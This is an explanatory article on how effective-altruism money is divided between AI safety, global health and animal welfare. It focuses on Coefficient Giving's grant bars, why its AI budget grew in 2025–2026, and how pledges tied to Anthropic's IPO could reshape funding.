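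If Coefficient gives $2.63 billion in 2026, Longview directs nothing more after June, and everyone else gives what they gave in 2025, AI would receive about a third of all EA money. AI's share would then have risen much more across the movement than within Coefficient, mainly because Coefficient would account for two thirds of the total instead of half, and it gives a larger share of its money to AI than the rest of the movement does. A third may be too high, though, since Moore expects GiveWell's growth to speed up.

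## Why did AI funding grow, and did other causes lose by it?

Most of the growth in AI funding came from Coefficient Giving, which decided in 2023 to spend more on catastrophic risks and later found more research worth funding. Another reason is that it now expects both very powerful AI and many new donors within a few years. Other causes probably lost some money to AI in 2023 and 2024. Since then their funding has grown, but their share of the total has fallen. The largest single increase of 2026 went to global health.

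### How Coefficient divides its money

Within global health, Coefficient tries to make the last dollar spent in each area do the same amount of good. If one more dollar for vaccines would help people more than one more dollar for clean air, money should move to vaccines until the difference disappears. In practice, Coefficient sets a minimum score, or "bar", that every grant must reach.

In July 2026, Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for health and wellbeing grants from 2,000x to 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient assumes that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year as to someone on $50,000. Giving cash to the poorer person therefore scores 100x, and a grant must do ten times as much good per dollar to meet the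 new bar. A health programme must add a year of healthy life for every $100 spent, compared with about $50 under the old bar.

Changes in the bar affect health funding much more than AI funding. Berger explained in 2024 that health grants cluster near the bar, while catastrophic-risk grants range from far above it to far below. Suppose each field has $1 billion of possible grants, with the health grants all scoring between 1,000x and 2,000x and the catastrophic-risk grants spread evenly from zero to 10,000x. Lowering the bar from 2,000x to 1,000x then adds $1 billion of health grants but only $100 million of catastrophic-risk grants. Raising it again removes the same amounts. The shared scale is only for illustration, since Coefficient has a separate bar for catastrophic risks.

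This method doesn't work for choosing between health, animals and AI, because the answer depends on values, and more data won't settle those. Someone who thinks animal suffering matters even a little may rate work on factory farming far above health programmes, while someone who thinks it doesn't matter will rate that work worthless. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four sets of assumptions, or worldviews, centred on health, catastrophic risk, scientific progress and animals. Coefficient gives each a budget according to how credible it finds the worldview overall. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to giving each pot of money to a different person, who spends it according to their own values.

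In 2018 Open Philanthropy suggested that the imaginary people representing each worldview might make deals, so that a worldview gets more money when it has unusually good uses for it. It also expected to give at least half of its capital to long-termist work. AI and biosecurity received about 40% of Coefficient's giving in 2025, so the growth since 2023 is partly a delayed move towards the 2018 plan.

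Coefficient splits its money between worldviews. One could object that a philanthropist can't go bankrupt and should therefore put everything into the best guess, and Coefficient accepts that splitting the money fails to maximise impact by any single standard. But it argues that a funder who backed only one worldview would soon run out of that worldview's best grants while leaving excellent ones unfunded elsewhere. That is a good reason to split the money, but it doesn't show how to divide it. Coefficient admits it has no precise formula, and Tuna and Moskovitz have the final say over their own money.

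### Why the AI budget grew

At the end of 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff began working out how to advise the couple on dividing money between health and catastrophic risks. Berger said the deciding factor was the change in the funder's available assets, which had fallen by about half during 2022, largely because of Meta's share price, and had then recovered half of the loss. Health grants cluster near the minimum standard for funding, so a funder with less money should cut health more than catastrophic risks.

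The collapse of FTX also strengthened the case for funding work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the FTX Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars eventually, and losing it cut the forecast of future funding for catastrophic risks by more than half. Where it lacks better data, Open Philanthropy assumes that doubling a field's funding adds the same amount of good however large the field is. On that assumption, halving the funding means the next dollar does twice as much good.

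ChatGPT had also made governments interested in AI risk, while few other philanthropists were funding work on it. Open Philanthropy therefore decided to aim to roughly double its catastrophic-risk spending over a few years, if it could do so without lowering its standards for grants. Berger thought this might be possible because the supply of projects that met those standards had been growing by about 50% a year.

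In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety research the year before. The organisation had struggled to hire senior specialists, and its earlier technical grants had disappointed. Meanwhile AI models had become capable enough for researchers to test warnings that had previously been theoretical. This made technical research a better use of money, but Open Philanthropy was late to notice. It then published a detailed call for proposals and made more than 200 technical grants in 2025.

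Berger's view of AI also changed. He had spent most of his career there on health and US policy, and had doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. In the March 2026 letter from Coefficient Giving, he wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had been much more accurate than he had. He was still cautious about how much AI giving would rise in 2026, because grantmakers had to divide their time between existing grantees and new organisations.

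By September, Coefficient Giving expected its AI commitments to nearly triple. Staff time was still the main constraint, but staff now granted much more money per hour of work. The grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI alone come to almost $300 million. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million for him to set up an institute.

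Resolution's grant shows that a new organisation can take in a large sum at once, so the trade-off Berger described was weaker than he feared. But giving quickly also has risks. In 2024 Berger said he wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some giving in the FTX years, and it is too early to know whether the new grants will avoid these.

Coefficient is also hurrying because it expects new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thinks money today is worth more to them than money in two years. If rich donors arrive in 2028, Coefficient's dollars will do less good then, so it should spend them sooner. Losing a large future donor in 2022 also led to more AI spending, but that decision was about which field to fund, while this one is mainly about when. By the reasoning of 2023, Coefficient should also favour fields the new donors are likely to neglect.

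### What EA members and leaders wanted

For years AI received much less than people in the movement thought it should. At the 2020 EA Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run EA organisations, attendees wanted 28% of resources to go to AI, according to 80,000 Hours. Todd estimated that AI received 13% of money and labour combined in 2019.

Ordinary members wanted slightly less for AI and much more for health. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey Cause Prioritization*, reported the answers of about 600 people surveyed in the winter of 2023–24. Rethink Priorities asked 25 people at a later leaders' meeting a similar question about money in its *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*.

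| | AI | Global health | Farm animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' ideal, 2020 | 28% | 9% | 8% |
| Members' ideal, 2023–24 | 23% | 30% | 19% |
| Leaders' ideal, 2024 | 27% | 16% | 15% |
| Actual money and labour, 2019 | 13% | 30% | 12% |
| Actual money, 2025 | 18–24% | about 50% | – |

By 2025 AI's share of funding had risen to roughly the average that each group wanted. If it reaches a third in 2026, it will exceed both averages, although leaders may well want more for AI now than they did in 2024. Their individual answers that year ranged from about 5% to 45%.

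Global health is now the cause whose share of EA funding is furthest from what the leaders wanted, because nobody controls the total and many of GiveWell's donors won't fund anything else. GiveWell's donors other than Coefficient gave about $490 million in 2025, roughly a quarter of all EA money. Even if Coefficient had moved all its health giving to other causes, health would still have had more than the 16% share the leaders wanted. EA giving would have to reach about $3.1 billion for $490 million to be 16% of it. Todd hoped the gap would close this way, through growth in other causes and without cuts to health.

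The leaders' ideal may also be unreliable, because its low figure for health could reflect who was invited to their meetings. Grayden, a reader commenting on the members' survey, argued that the organisers had historically not invited people who promoted global health. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the 2020 meeting had an especially high concentration of staff from longtermist organisations. In 2024, when the organisers chose attendees with a focus on EA's branding and funding, the ideal share for health was higher than in a 2019 leaders' survey, while AI's was about the same.

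### Did global health pay for AI's growth?

The best evidence that other causes lost money to AI comes from 2022 to 2024, when Open Philanthropy's total giving was flat by Giving What We Can's estimate, so more money for AI meant less for something else. Rubens inferred from his breakdown of the longtermist grants that the money came from causes outside longtermism. GiveWell's recommendations seem the obvious candidate. Open Philanthropy cut its support for them to $100 million a year, and in 2024 it gave only $87 million, according to Berger.

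The timing fits less well, because Open Philanthropy announced the cut in 2023, when its catastrophic-risk giving had barely begun to grow. Berger gave other reasons for it. GiveWell had attracted other large donors, who were already paying for many of its best projects. Open Philanthropy also thought it could do more good per dollar through its own programmes in areas such as health research and animal welfare, which it planned to maintain or expand. Some of the money GiveWell lost probably went to those programmes.

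The sums were also fairly small. Even if the figures for 2023 and 2024 were fully comparable, AI funding would have risen by only about $120 million, and the true increase was probably well below that. Still, the same review covered both the cut to GiveWell and the plan to expand catastrophic-risk work, so it is fair to say that some of the money cut from health later went to AI.

In 2025 other causes received a smaller share of funding but no less money. If Coefficient's total rose from $650 million to $1 billion, funding for causes other than AI and biosecurity grew from about $450 million to $585 million, while its share of the total fell from 70% to 58%. Roughly $100 million of Coefficient's growth came from donors other than Good Ventures. Even if all of that went to these other causes, Good Ventures' own support for them would have held roughly steady.

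Coefficient Giving then put $1 billion towards GiveWell's recommendations in July 2026, because it wanted to bring its bar into line with GiveWell's. GiveWell scores grants against a different benchmark, and had lowered its bar from 8x to 6x earlier in the year. Coefficient's new bar of 1,000x is roughly 4.5x on GiveWell's scale, so a grant that just passed GiveWell's bar was about a third better than one that just passed Coefficient's. Moving money to GiveWell would therefore do more good. At Coefficient's old bar of 2,000x, or about 9x on GiveWell's scale, the comparison had favoured Coefficient's own grants.

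GiveWell's programmes can also absorb large sums quickly, because many deliver health services directly, and Coefficient needs few extra staff to fund them. Berger likes that their strong evidence balances Coefficient's riskier grants. Otis Reid, who runs Coefficient's health and wellbeing work, thinks the comparison of bars already accounts for that.

AI helped cause this increase. Coefficient lowered its bar because it expected Good Ventures and others to give much more to health in future. Berger had written in March that the AI boom seemed likely to produce a surge of philanthropy. Coefficient also thinks that AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner. It called the $1 billion a "one-off surge", but in November it promised another $3.5 billion for the next two years.

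Someone who holds only the health worldview would still object that the AI money should have gone to health, even in a year when health giving grows severalfold. At $100 for a year of healthy life, the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026 could buy about 10 million such years, or somewhat fewer if Coefficient had to lower its cost-effectiveness bar further to spend the money.

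### AI safety's own funding gap

Some people worried that AI was taking money from health, but Benjamin Todd argued in December 2024 that AI safety didn't have enough. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, he wrote that the field had grown quickly since ChatGPT and that its funding had not kept pace.

More than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. These included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, outreach to high schools, and the rationality community around the website LessWrong. Good Ventures also gave little or nothing to many think tanks outside the US, and as a foundation it could not pay for political campaigns.

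Todd guessed that the donors whom groups in these areas could approach held only about a quarter of the field's money. He had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where he estimated that such groups had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups did. The fund had planned to allocate $5 million to $15 million in that round. It allocated more than $19 million and still left gaps.

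Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) largely agreed. Coefficient said it could usually offer outside donors AI grants that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar in the field. This was partly because Good Ventures turned down some excellent projects, and partly because policy groups need the right donors as well as enough money. For example, conservative groups benefit from conservative funders, and groups working on European policy benefit from European ones.

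The total has since grown enormously, but the field depends more than before on one grantmaker, Coefficient, which supplied about 70% of EA's AI money in 2025. Growth in Coefficient's funding does little for groups that Good Ventures declines to fund, so the gap Todd described could persist even though the field has much more money overall.

### Money from Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A month earlier, the pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

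If the founders gave 1% of the pledged money to AI safety each year, they would match what Coefficient expects to commit to AI in 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings would together create $370 billion in charitable assets, according to Smith. If donors spent 10% of that a year, they would spend $37 billion, four to five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending.

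The founders can still change their minds about their pledges, which Anthropic's filing for the offering describes as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The filing doesn't specify when they will give, how much or to whom, according to *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic has already put about 5% of its shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth roughly $74 billion a few days after the offering. It also matches employees' donations at up to three to one, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), but many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

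How much money reaches AI safety depends on the share price, how fast donors give, and which causes they choose. If the founders' pledged shares lose half their value, and the founders give away 5% of them a year with 30% of that going to AI safety, it would get about $840 million a year. If the shares hold their value, and the founders give away 10% a year with half going to AI safety, it would get $5.6 billion a year.

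Their choice of causes is the hardest part to predict. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, so some of the money may follow Coefficient's split, with about a third going to AI. But charities for global health and animals are also seeking money from these donors, and the philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Berger said he had "basically no idea" what to expect, because the donors are just a group of individuals.

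If these donors do favour AI safety, the field's funding will depend on the success of Anthropic, a company the field is supposed to scrutinise. A group that tests Anthropic's models or campaigns for stricter laws could lower the value of the shares that fund it. Even if donors never interfere, grantees might avoid work that could upset them. People who made their money at an AI company may also prefer technical research to campaigns against AI companies. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Many of Coefficient's main AI grantees already want to avoid relying on one donor for most of their budget.

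The money might also never arrive. Open Philanthropy's forecast of tens of billions from FTX was badly wrong, and grantees who had made plans around FTX's promises suffered. Coefficient Giving thinks future funding for health is as likely to be far above its forecast as to be low or zero. A crash in AI shares would now hurt malaria charities as well as safety researchers, because Coefficient has encouraged both to expand in expectation of new donors.
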